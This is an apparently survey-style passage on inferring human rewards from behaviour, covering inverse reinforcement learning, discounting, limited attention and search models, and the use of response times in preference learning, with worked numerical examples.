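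This guarantee requires the observer to know β and fix the sum of the rewards by convention. The learner must try every option at least once and end up knowing the true reward, and the bound is weak when they take some option very rarely. The result therefore covers ignorance that experience corrects, but not our walker, who may never stop giving in to doughnuts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their noisily rational learner doesn't represent the limits of human rationality, because following the formula exactly would require perfect estimates.

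### What economists have to assume

Economists have faced the same problem since the 1980s in *dynamic discrete choice*, the study of people who choose repeatedly from a list of options with later consequences. They usually assume that people maximise expected discounted reward, and that choices that look like errors reflect passing tastes. In their review, Rawat and Rust explain why these assumptions aren't enough to determine the reward.

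If a person faces ten situations with three options in each, a complete record of their behaviour provides 20 independent numbers, two per situation. The unknowns are 30 rewards, one discount factor and 270 beliefs, because the person needs nine probabilities to predict where each of the 30 combinations of situation and option will lead. Economists make up the difference with further assumptions.

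Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, so the beliefs can be estimated from what actually happened. This excludes people with false beliefs, such as someone who walks to a noodle shop thinking it is open when it is closed. Rawat and Rust point out that newer methods, which learn directly from recorded transitions without a model of the environment, still make this assumption implicitly.

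Many economists also assume a value for the discount factor. They can instead estimate it if they assume rational expectations and restrict the reward in certain ways. According to one result that Rawat and Rust cite, observing experts with different planning horizons reveals both the discount factor and the reward.

That leaves 30 unknown rewards but only 20 numbers from the behaviour to determine them. Economists often choose one option in each situation, called the *anchor*, and assume that they know its reward. With these ten rewards known, the behaviour determines the other 20 exactly. The ratio of two options' choice probabilities gives the difference in their long-run value, and economists use the anchor's reward to convert these differences into rewards.

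A wrong anchor does no visible damage, because the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust illustrate the danger with a reward that anyone can write down without estimating anything, the logarithm of the probability of each choice:

r̂(s, a) = ln π(a | s).

A noisily rational agent with reward r̂ behaves exactly as the real person does. But r̂ assigns the value of an action's consequences to the action itself. If a commuter buys a season ticket most months, then under r̂ buying the ticket is enjoyable in itself, so we would predict that the commuter will keep buying tickets after the trains become free.

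The anchor is more credible when the situation supplies one. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction by Lee, Sudhir and Wang, who assumed that a reader who quits a story gets a reward of zero from then on. If quitting is actually worth the same nonzero amount at every episode, the error shifts every episode's estimated reward equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. If quitting is worth more at some episodes than at others, perhaps because the reader has exams coming, the model will underestimate the reward of those episodes.

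Some predictions don't depend on the anchor, and economists have worked out conditions for recognising them. They have also tested whole models. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Todd and Wolpin, whose model, fitted only to the control group of a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond. This is good evidence that the model describes how people react to new circumstances, but it doesn't rule out the reversed pair, which produces the same reactions. Rawat and Rust also note that little work in either field covers people who aren't fully rational, or shows whether the cause is an inability to optimise or mistaken beliefs.

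### The same planner with two rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask how much an observer can learn about a hyperbolic discounter whose planner is completely known. In their example, a person can join a gym (reward −1) or go home. A member can exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home. With the discount parameter k = 1, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before the person joins, which is better than going home. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

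A naive person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who keeps to the original plan and exercises. The three would behave alike under exponential discounting, the only form of discounting that avoids these preference reversals.

For naive and sophisticated people whose choices are slightly noisy, Skalse and Abate prove that the whole policy determines the reward except for one free number per state. Cao and colleagues had found the same for exponential discounters. In the gym example, changing the free number for the new-member state can lower both rewards available to a new member by 30 and raise the reward for joining by 15 to compensate, since a reward one step away counts for half.

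| Event | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Going home without joining | 0 | 0 |

The altered reward could belong to someone who loves signing up for things and resents them afterwards. In advance, joining and exercising is still worth 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising is still worse than going home by 1. A naive person therefore behaves the same under either reward, and so does a sophisticated person.

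A helper who wants to give later rewards their full weight should act differently under the two rewards. Joining and exercising adds up to 13 under the original reward, so the helper should get the person to the gym, but it adds up to −2 under the altered one, so the person is better off at home. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the two kinds of discounting give the same weight to a reward one step away.

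The theorem shows only that at least one counterpart is misleading. In the gym example, the helper's advice changes only if going home after joining is worth less than −26. An economist who anchored that option at zero would recover the original reward, and even a rough idea of how bad people feel about skipping the gym might be enough to rule out a value that low.

A different environment would also help distinguish the original reward from the altered one. Suppose new members had to wait one step before using the gym, and waiting had no reward of its own. Viewed in advance, joining and exercising would be worth 1.17 under the original reward and 6.17 under the altered one, so people with the altered reward would join more often.

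A helper that settles on the original reward must still decide which valuation to act on. The person favours exercising by 1 when about to join, but favours going home by 1 once at the gym. Evans and colleagues would ignore the discounting and count the full 13, so the helper would take the person to the gym even though they would want to go home on arrival.

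## Planners with limited attention and computation

The steep discounting in the gym example is one of hundreds of listed human biases. A researcher who models these biases individually must guess which ones apply to a given person, and each adds at least one unknown parameter to the model. Other researchers start from a limit that everybody shares, such as how much people can attend to or how long they can think, and work out what errors it would cause.

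*Resource rationality* is the hypothesis that people use their limited mental resources about as well as anyone could. Out of all the ways of reaching a decision, a resource-rational person uses the one with the highest value of

expected reward of the resulting action − cost of the thinking.

Suppose our canteen's menu grows to forty dishes. Their values to the customer are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and reading about a dish takes effort worth 0.4. If the customer reads n descriptions and takes the best of those dishes, it is worth 10n/(n + 1) on average. Subtracting the effort leaves 6.3 for three descriptions, 6.4 for four, 6.33 for five and −6.2 for all forty. The customer therefore does best to read four, and misses the best dish on the menu nine days in ten. On those days, an observer who assumes that they read everything will wrongly conclude that they like their dish better than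 all 36 they never read about.

The model also predicts how the error changes. If photographs cut the effort to 0.1 per dish, the customer should look at nine dishes. Experiments have described departures from rationality for half a century, and researchers now use theories of limited cognition to try to explain and predict them, as Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues point out in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025).

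### Cognitive architectures

Resource rationality doesn't always specify how the mind carries out its calculations. A *cognitive architecture* does, because it is a general model of the mind's fixed parts (memory, attention, learning, action selection) and how they interact. Two of the best known are ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed with colleagues, and Soar, by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom. In both, if-then rules respond to the current contents of a working memory. In ACT-R, recalling a fact takes time and can fail, because memories grow stronger with use and fade without it. When Soar's rules don't determine the next step, it creates a subgoal to find one and can store the answer as a new rule. Researchers use the same parts to model many tasks, from mental arithmetic to driving, so they have less freedom to invent a new bias for each task.

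Suppose the canteen serves soup at a counter round the corner, which the customer has seen once. Under ACT-R's standard equations, with settings chosen for convenience, the odds of remembering the counter t days later are c/t, where c measures how good the customer's memory is. If c = 4, the probability is 80% after one day, 50% after four and 20% after sixteen. A customer who takes soup whenever they remember the counter will take it less and less often, even though they like it as much as before.

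We can write down the probability of each lunch in this small example, but a full architecture usually has too many random steps for this, so we can't apply Bayes' rule directly. *Simulation-based inference* instead simulates behaviour under many parameter settings and keeps the settings whose output resembles the real record. If a group of similar customers takes soup at rates of 80%, 50% and 20% after the three delays, runs with c = 4 will match far more often than runs with c = 1, which average 50%, 20% and 6%. Newer versions train a neural network on the simulated runs to estimate the probable settings from behaviour.

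The researcher can add a preference to the unknowns, such as the chance q that a customer takes soup when they remember it. A rate of 50% after four days fits c = 4 with q = 1, but it also fits a perfect memory with q = 0.5. Data from several delays can distinguish these two explanations if the appetite for soup doesn't also fade. A customer with a perfect memory whose appetite fades exactly along ACT-R's forgetting curve would behave just like a forgetful customer with a constant appetite, so the researcher has to assume that tastes stay constant, which ACT-R doesn't establish.

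### Planning in a simplified world

Attention is another limit. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan in a simplified picture of their situation, which they call a *construal*. Their model, *value-guided construal*, has three steps. The person chooses which objects to represent, finds the best plan in a world that contains only those objects, and carries out that plan in the real world, where the objects they left out can still get in the way. The value of a construal c is

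VOR(c) = U(π<sub>c</sub>) − C(c).

VOR stands for "value of representation", π<sub>c</sub> is the plan made in the simplified world, U(π<sub>c</sub>) is the reward that plan earns in the real world, and C(c) is the number of objects in the construal, which represents the effort of keeping them in mind. An object is therefore worth representing only if including it raises U(π<sub>c</sub>) by more than it raises C(c).

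Banerjee and colleagues add habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice by default, while someone from southern California may not. In their version, the probability of a construal is proportional to

exp(VOR(c) + Σ λ<sub>i</sub> n<sub>i</sub>(c)),

where n<sub>i</sub>(c) is the number of objects of type i in the construal and λ<sub>i</sub> is the driver's bias towards noticing that type. A negative λ makes the driver likely to overlook it.

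The example is a small road grid with two patches of ice. Reaching the destination earns 100 points, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the drive. A car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with unlimited attention avoids both patches. With a bias of −10 against noticing ice, the driver crosses the first patch and avoids the second. With a bias of −100, the driver crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

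A simplified road shows why the same bias has different effects. Suppose one patch of ice lies between cones and the other between parked cars, and the driver has already noticed everything except the ice. Going round either patch loses 2 points. Crossing the patch between cones loses 0.4 × 10 = 4 points on average, so noticing it gains 2. Crossing the patch between parked cars loses 0.4 × 200 = 80 on average, because a crash also forfeits the 100 points for arriving, so noticing it gains 78. Paying attention to each patch deducts 1 point.

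| Bias about ice (λ) | Total for noticing the ice between cones | Chance of noticing it | Total for noticing the ice between parked cars | Chance of noticing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 73% | 78 − 1 = 77 | Nearly 100% |
| −10 | −9 | 0.01% | 67 | Nearly 100% |
| −100 | −99 | Nearly 0% | −23 | Nearly 0% |

The penalty for paying attention also lets us infer the scale of the rewards, which a noisy-rationality model allows only if β is known. If we halved every reward, an unbiased driver would notice the ice between cones only half the time. But this inference works only because the model fixes the penalty at one point per object. If the penalty were unknown, we couldn't distinguish small rewards and a small penalty from large rewards and a large penalty.

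Ho and colleagues tested value-guided construal on people. In one experiment, 161 participants steered a dot through twelve mazes, each with a different arrangement of seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model predicted their ratings. A harder test used mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but still mattered for finding it. After each maze, participants had to say which of two obstacles had been in it, and they tended to remember the ones the model predicted they would represent. The researchers also compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors, including search strategies and visual cues, and dropping it worsened the statistical fit most. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming, 2025) used the same kind of maze and found that spatial attention also shapes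 what people represent.

These experiments provide little evidence about how people find a good construal. Someone who calculated VOR for every set of objects would have to solve the full maze many times, which is the work a construal is supposed to save. Ho and colleagues claim only that the objects people notice are close to those this calculation would select.

### Inferring what a driver overlooks

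*Attention-aware inverse planning* inverts the model to infer a driver's biases λ from a record of their driving. Banerjee and colleagues look for the biases that make the record most probable, summing over all the construals the driver might have had. They simulated 1,000 drivers, each with their own biases about ice, cones and parked cars, on 25 small roads. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well and the bias about parked cars less well. A driver who overlooks a parked car may lose 200 points, so a bias of 50 points either way seldom changes whether they notice it. A bias is therefore harder to infer from driving when the oversight it affects is more dangerous.

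They then asked whether standard IRL could explain the same driving with a different reward. They simulated 100 drives by a driver who tended to overlook ice, and fitted a model of a driver who sees everything but may get a bonus for driving on ice between cones. The model's randomness and discount rate were also adjustable. The fitted driver was more erratic, sometimes failed to arrive, and mostly crossed only one of the two icy spots, whereas the original driver had crossed both about equally often.

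A more flexible reward could have matched how often the driver took each action by making particular patches of ice enjoyable to drive on, much like the reward that made buying a season ticket enjoyable in itself. The experiment therefore shows only that a simple, sensible reward can't always reproduce the behaviour that limited attention causes, not that no reward can.

For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. A driving program steered one car while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. To simulate limited attention, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the program. In one scene, when the only visible vehicle was behind the program's car, the program drove straight for its destination and crashed. Twelve minutes of driving by each of 215 simulated drivers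 was enough to recover three biases in which vehicles the drivers watched, based on the vehicles' direction and movement.

In all of these tests, the observer knows the reward or, in the comparison with IRL, most of it. The method estimates the planner with the reward held fixed, so it doesn't separate the two. Someone who slides into cones may have overlooked the ice or may not mind hitting cones. Observing these drivers on a dry road could distinguish them, because only the one who doesn't mind would hit cones there. This test relies on the rest of the model being right, and Banerjee and colleagues leave joint inference of rewards and biases to later work. Their drivers all follow the model that the observer fits. Recovering the biases therefore shows that driving contains enough information to estimate them if people's attention works as the model says. Testing that assumption would require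 data from people.

### Limits on search

A person may notice everything relevant and still not have time to think it through. Imagine an agent that picks an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to reach, but goes for the blue star when the orange one lies behind a harder maze, even though the route is no longer. Noisy rationality can't explain the change, because it depends only on what each option is worth and not on how hard the answer is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, use this example to motivate a model with a hidden *budget*, the number of steps of computation an agent takes before it acts:

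P(a | s) = Σ P(b) π(a | s; R, b),

where the sum runs over possible budgets b, and π(a | s; R, b) is the chance that an agent with reward R takes action a after b steps of computation.

Trying every budget separately would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues model thinking with *anytime algorithms*, which can stop after any step and give the best answer so far. One run up to the largest budget then yields the answers for all the smaller ones.

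Their first test used simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead, depending on their budget, and judged the positions they reached by a rule of thumb. The observer inferred the exit values and the budgets together, and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves correctly, compared with 20% for noisy rationality. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors came from the inferred rewards, which are the part a helper needs. The observer could separate reward from budget because it knew the search procedure and the form of the rule of thumb, and assumed that all the agents valued the exits alike.

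The researchers used chess for human data. They first trained a network on about six million moves to estimate how good a position is for each player, then fitted budgets to about 75,000 more. The inferred budget rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time allowed per move. The model predicted 44.2% of moves correctly, slightly more than the 43.8% for the best rival model. To separate reward from budget, the researchers assumed that everybody plays to win, rather than inferring both together. Under this assumption, a parent who plays badly to let a child win would look like somebody who hardly thinks ahead.

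Jacob and colleagues also studied a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player would interpret a word. The weakest pairs appeared to use words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener. Again, the researchers assumed the players' motive, which was to be understood.

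*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person as an agent that plans a little, acts, and plans again. Whenever the agent reaches the end of its plan or meets something unexpected, it searches for a new plan until a randomly chosen search budget runs out. In one puzzle, an agent can collect one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, but it should have collected two other keys first, and it can no longer reach the gem. An observer using this model still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

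The table compares this method with two versions of IRL that assume noisy rationality. It gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first when given three-quarters of the agent's actions.

| Task | Goals on the list | Interrupted search | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality, told in advance which states the agents would visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
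| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The large gaps in the gem and server tasks come mainly from the amount of computation ordinary noisy rationality requires. It needs a plan for every state in advance, and in those tasks the calculation never finished. Once the researchers specified where to focus the calculation, noisy rationality was 5 to 19 percentage points more accurate than interrupted search in all four tasks.

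Eight volunteers' judgements of ten routes, some of which included backtracking or failure, correlated more strongly with those of interrupted search (0.89) than with those of noisy rationality (0.51). This agreement doesn't show that the planner is right, but the method also identified the goals of five real players in 79% of gem puzzles and 73% of word puzzles at the same stage.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer the goal and the plans together, treating the search budget as a hidden variable. They fix the planner's general persistence and randomness beforehand and give the observer a short list of possible goals. The observer must conclude that the agent that wasted a key wants one of the gems, because the list doesn't include the goal of losing all of them.

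### Foresight that changes with the situation

How far ahead people look may vary from one moment to the next. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people who steered a pedestrian across simulated traffic and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Their method trains several policies on one learned reward, summed over a different number of steps for each policy. The range is 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and 12 to 24 for drivers, where 24 steps take 4.8 seconds. Another network sets each policy's weight in each state.

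The table shows how often each method's likeliest action matched the person's, in episodes that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight that varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

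Letting foresight vary improved prediction, but copying the person's actions without inferring any reward predicted them better still.

Kim and colleagues first learn the reward with every planning depth weighted equally, then hold it fixed and fit the weights. They separate reward from foresight by assuming that a person has the same reward however far ahead they look. During training they also add some of the task's own rewards at the end of an episode, such as a penalty for a collision, so that the whole reward doesn't have to be inferred from behaviour. They don't treat the learned reward as the person's true one. Its correlation with the reward that standard IRL learned from the same people was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. This could mean that both methods found something real about people's preferences, or that they share an error.

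The label "foresight" is also open to question. Each policy comes with an estimate of what will happen beyond its last step, so even a shallow policy takes some account of the distant future. Kim and colleagues show that if these estimates were perfect, every depth would on average give a policy the same guidance in training. The policies differ because the estimates are imperfect.

To test the label, Kim and colleagues compared changes in depth near other vehicles with questionnaire scores. Drivers who described themselves as more impulsive showed a larger shift, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for task performance. The result for pedestrians was weaker and could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more erratic choices near a vehicle could produce a similar shift, and suggest putting people under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth changes.

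### Optimal for what?

If people use their limited resources well, some apparent biases may not be mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann considered using this idea to get around their own theorem. A researcher might show that a bias was the best use of limited computation in our ancestors' environments, and so learn which planners are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which is certainly false.

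A procedure is optimal only relative to a goal, so a researcher has to settle on a goal before using a planner's limits to explain its choices. Taking the nearest cake works well for an animal that needs calories and rarely finds sugar. If the researcher assumes that the canteen customer's goal is to get calories, choosing the cake is not a mistake, and a helper should order it every day. If the goal is to eat well and live long, the same choice has to be explained by a limit, such as paying too little attention to the salad.

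A defender of resource rationality can reply that the formula works with whatever the person wants, not just evolution's goal. Researchers can study limits on attention and computation in tasks where the person's goal is hardly in dispute. Ho and colleagues asked participants to reach a marked square in a maze, so participants' memories of the obstacles could test the account of attention without inferring a reward. In chess, the inferred budget grew when players had more time, and extra time should change how much they think but not whether they want to win. Researchers can also record part of the search directly by making people click to reveal each piece of information. They could then use a planner tested in these ways to infer rewards when nobody knows the goal.

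This is a good answer to the point about evolution, and it supports the planner with evidence other than the choices being explained. It depends on people allocating their attention in daily life much as they do in an experiment, which further experiments can check. It also depends on people directing their attention towards getting what they want. Memory tests can't check that, because the reversed pair would produce the same results. A participant who wanted to avoid the marked square, but whose planner reversed that wish before choosing what to notice and where to go, would remember the same obstacles and take the same path to the square.

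## What response times and information search reveal

Response times, eye movements and logs of what someone looked up can record part of a decision as it happens. Psychologists call such measurements *process data*. The canteen customer's lunches fixed only the product βΔ, where β is how carefully they choose and Δ is the reward gap between cake and salad. How long they hesitate at the counter can help separate β from Δ.

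### Evidence that builds up

The *drift-diffusion model* is the dominant account of response times in psychology and neuroscience. While the customer considers the dishes, evidence for cake over salad builds up at an average rate v (the *drift*), with random fluctuations. The customer takes cake when the total reaches a boundary at +a, and salad when it reaches −a. The drift represents the reward gap Δ. The boundary is part of the planner, because it sets how much evidence the customer waits for. A larger a makes choices slower and more consistent.

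If the fluctuations have a strength of one unit and the total starts midway between the boundaries, then

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)),

mean decision time = (a / v) tanh(av).

The formula for P(cake) is the noisy-rationality formula with β = 2a, so an 80% rate of choosing cake gives 2av = 1.39, or av = 0.69. The share of cake choices minus the share of salad choices equals tanh(av), which is 0.6 here. The mean decision time is then 0.6 × a/v seconds, which gives a second equation that the lunch choices alone couldn't provide.

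| Mean decision time | a / v | Drift v | Boundary a | P(cake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 80% |
| 2.4 s | 4 | 0.42 | 1.67 | 80% |

The slower customer has half the preference for cake and decides with twice the caution.

These values are in units of the customer's own noise. If the noise were twice as strong, doubling both v and a would produce the same choices and response times. Comparing this customer's gap with another person's therefore requires assuming that both people's evidence is equally noisy.

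The times also don't show which lunches were mistakes, because cake and salad choices take equally long on average when the decision process starts midway between fixed boundaries.

Response times also don't rule out the reversed pair. Suppose the quick customer's drift is −0.83, so the evidence favours salad, but they take cake when the total reaches the lower boundary. The total then mirrors the original, so every choice probability and response time stays the same. To infer which dish the customer prefers, an observer must still assume that people take the dish their evidence favours.

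### Preferences without a model of the noise

The drift-diffusion model specifies how the noise behaves, and a wrong specification can reverse the inferred preference. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) look for conclusions that hold however the noise behaves. In their setting, each option's utility varies between occasions, and the person chooses the option with the higher utility at that moment. The observer wants to know which option has the higher average utility, but can't infer this from choice frequencies alone without assuming something about how the utilities vary.

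Alós-Ferrer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a one-in-twenty chance of paying 20. The person's attitude to risk varies. They take the sure payment 60% of the time, but the lottery's average utility is about 0.05 higher, because when they favour the lottery, they often favour it by a wide margin. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that they prefer the sure payment.

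Response times help because people usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Let p be the probability of choosing x over y, and let F<sub>x</sub>(t) be the share of x choices that take no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is worth at least as much as y on average if

F<sub>y</sub>(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] F<sub>x</sub>(t) for every time t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the inequality easier to interpret. For any deadline, the person must have chosen x by then at least as often as y.

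The proof assumes only that a larger gap means a faster choice. The choices made before a given deadline are therefore those in which the momentary gap exceeded a certain size. If the condition holds at every deadline, then for every gap size, x leads by more than that at least as often as y does, so the average gap can't favour y.

Suppose that the customer takes cake at 80 lunches and salad at 20. If they make 10 of the cake choices and 5 of the salad choices within a second, the condition holds at that deadline. If the numbers are 10 and 15, it fails, because they may like salad very much on those 15 days. Even then, the test can't show that they prefer salad on average, since at a late enough deadline all 80 cake choices count against 20 salad choices. Under this theorem, response times can confirm the preference suggested by most of the choices or leave it in doubt, but they can't reverse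 it.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, despite this caution, the condition identifies every preference correctly when the noise is symmetric, as in the standard economic models, or when the drift-diffusion model generated the data.

An observer who assumes symmetric noise can also compare dishes that the canteen never offered together. Suppose the customer chooses cake over salad 80% of the time and cake over soup 60% of the time. For each pair, the observer finds the time within which the customer made a fraction (1 − p)/p of the cake choices, where p is the proportion of choices that were cake. The fraction is 25% for salad and 67% for soup. The time found for each pair corresponds to a momentary gap of twice the average gap. If the time is longer for salad than for soup, cake's lead over salad is smaller than its lead over soup, so the customer prefers salad to soup.

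The theorem does not require knowing the noise distribution, but it still assumes that people choose the option that is worth more to them at the moment.

### Learning from strong preferences

Response times are most useful when the choices hardly vary. With a boundary of 1, a customer whose drift towards cake is 2 chooses it 98% of the time, and one whose drift is 4 chooses it 99.97% of the time. An observer would need to watch many lunches to tell them apart by their choices. But the first customer decides in 0.48 seconds on average and the second in 0.25, so a few timed lunches would give a good indication of which is which.

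In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of an online shop whose visitors skip nearly every product. Their method codes each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average choice by the average decision time. Under the drift-diffusion model, this ratio equals v/a. Because a is the same for all of one person's options, the ratio is enough to rank them. The method then estimates how much each product feature contributes to the ratio.

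To test the method, Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated further choices from the fitted models. For all three datasets, a learner that used response times identified the best option more reliably than one that used only choices, though the times added little when preferences were weak.

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, while the error from their method of adding response times grows only polynomially. They also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images generated from text. They used an existing scoring model in place of people and generated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. The method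 recovered the scores more accurately than choices alone did. Like Li and colleagues' simulations, this test shows how much an observer could learn if people followed the drift-diffusion model.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) used real response times from an earlier experiment, in which participants chose between a smaller sum paid at once and a larger one paid later. For each person, the researchers fitted a model to 100 choices and predicted 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times made the predictions more accurate than using choices alone. It also raised the estimated discount factors, so an observer who ignored the times would have judged the same people to be less patient.

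### Many people, one answer each

Companies that train chatbots often ask anonymous annotators which of two answers is better, and pool the results. Pooling can misrepresent the average preference even with plenty of data. Suppose 70% of diners slightly prefer cake (drift v = 0.5), 30% strongly prefer salad (v = −2), and all have a boundary of 1. Together they choose cake 52% of the time, although the average drift is 0.25 in favour of salad. The salad lovers decide about twice as fast, in 0.48 seconds against 0.92, so response times provide information about the strength of preferences that the pooled choices leave out.

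Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that an observer can recover the average preference from choices and response times, even if each person answers only once and the boundary is unknown. The method estimates the boundary mainly from the fastest answers, since a distant boundary makes very fast answers rare. It then weights each choice according to its response time.

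The researchers tried this on 13,793 choices by 98 people from the same experiment on delayed payments. They first estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged them, then hid who had made which choice and tried to recover the average. On a scale where 1 means the correct balance between money and delay, the method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while a method using only choices levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both are close to 1, so the practical gain here was small. The average they tried to recover was also estimated from each person's choices under the standard formula, rather than taken from an independent record of what they wanted.

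The proof requires everyone to have the same boundary. If some people are more cautious than others, their slower answers can look like weaker preferences. Using average drift to measure what is best for the group also assumes that one unit of drift represents the same benefit to everyone.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that infers a new person's reward from examples, without further training. The paper proves that choice labels alone aren't always enough for this, and that adding response times solves the problem. Here too, the boundary is fixed in advance at the same value for everyone.

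### Slow answers with other causes

People may respond slowly because the text is long, the phone rang or they are tired. Even a constant delay affects the estimate. Suppose the quick canteen customer needs 0.3 seconds to find the dishes and move a hand, in addition to 0.6 seconds to decide. An observer who counted all 0.9 seconds as deliberation would estimate a drift of 0.68 instead of 0.83.

An observer can subtract a constant delay, and mistakes about it may do little harm. In Li and colleagues' simulations, ignoring the delay hardly changed which option the learner picked. Sawarni and colleagues designed their method so that small errors in the assumed delay have very little effect. A delay that varies with the question is harder to remove, because it can look like a difference in preference.

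*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's answers from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to give faster answers larger gaps in reward. This doesn't require a detailed model of response times, only that a faster answer from the same person usually means a stronger preference. In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 61 to 83% of the data.

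When Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a collection of judgements by 227 crowdworkers on answers to 5,323 prompts, they found that real response times were not a useful measure of preference strength. The method did work when they ranked the comparisons by how far four annotators agreed, which raised the score on a separate test by 3.0 percentage points. They suspect that the times failed because the annotators also had to rate several qualities of each answer and justify their choice, and the recorded time included this extra work. If so, a simpler form might give better data, but nobody can tell from these records how long the annotators spent choosing.

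Judging two long answers also consists largely of reading. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged 100 items in each of two datasets, taking nearly a minute per item on average. The researchers wanted to simulate each evaluator's judgements. Logs of the evaluators' on-screen actions helped least, though they cost nothing extra to collect. Spoken explanations, which evaluators gave afterwards, helped most but were by far the most expensive.

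de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, used mouse movements to record which passages annotators read. Annotators who took longer or followed a longer path through the text agreed less with one another. This is what we would expect if people are slow when two answers are nearly equal. But it would also happen if some texts were simply harder to understand. Re-reading went with higher agreement, so extra time isn't always a sign of doubt.

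### Paying to look

Researchers can record more of the process by hiding the information people need. In the Mouselab task, participants choose between gambles and must click to see each prize and probability. *Mouselab-MDP* extends this to planning. Callaway and colleagues (2022) used a version of it in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*. Participants move a spider from the centre of a web to one of its corners and collect the rewards along the way. All the rewards start hidden, and each click reveals one for a small fee. The researchers treat each click as a visible substitute for one step of thought.

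Two participants may take the same route after very different searches. One may have checked the far corners and worked backwards, while the other looked only at the next step and was lucky. In *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, Jain and colleagues (2022) infer each participant's strategy on each trial from the sequence of clicks. They compare how likely the recorded clicks would be under different strategies. For example, if one strategy picks a far corner for each early click 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, two early clicks on far corners multiply the odds in favour of the first strategy by 81. Repeating this for every trial shows how a person's planning changes with practice.

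The experimenters set both the rewards and the cost of the clicks that stand in for thinking. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores a strategy by the total reward on the chosen path minus the cost of the clicks. *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?* (2022) describes an experiment whose four conditions combine a narrow or wide range of rewards with low or high click costs. The experiment was designed to show that people gradually adjust how much they plan to its costs and benefits. Because researchers know the rewards and click costs, they can calculate the best strategy and measure how far each participant falls short of it.

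As in the chess study, the researchers learn about the planner by holding the reward fixed, but participants may not pursue the reward they are given. If a click deducts one point and improves the route by three points on average, anyone who cares only about points should click. A participant who wants to finish early may skip it, and the researcher will mistake this different goal for a poor strategy.

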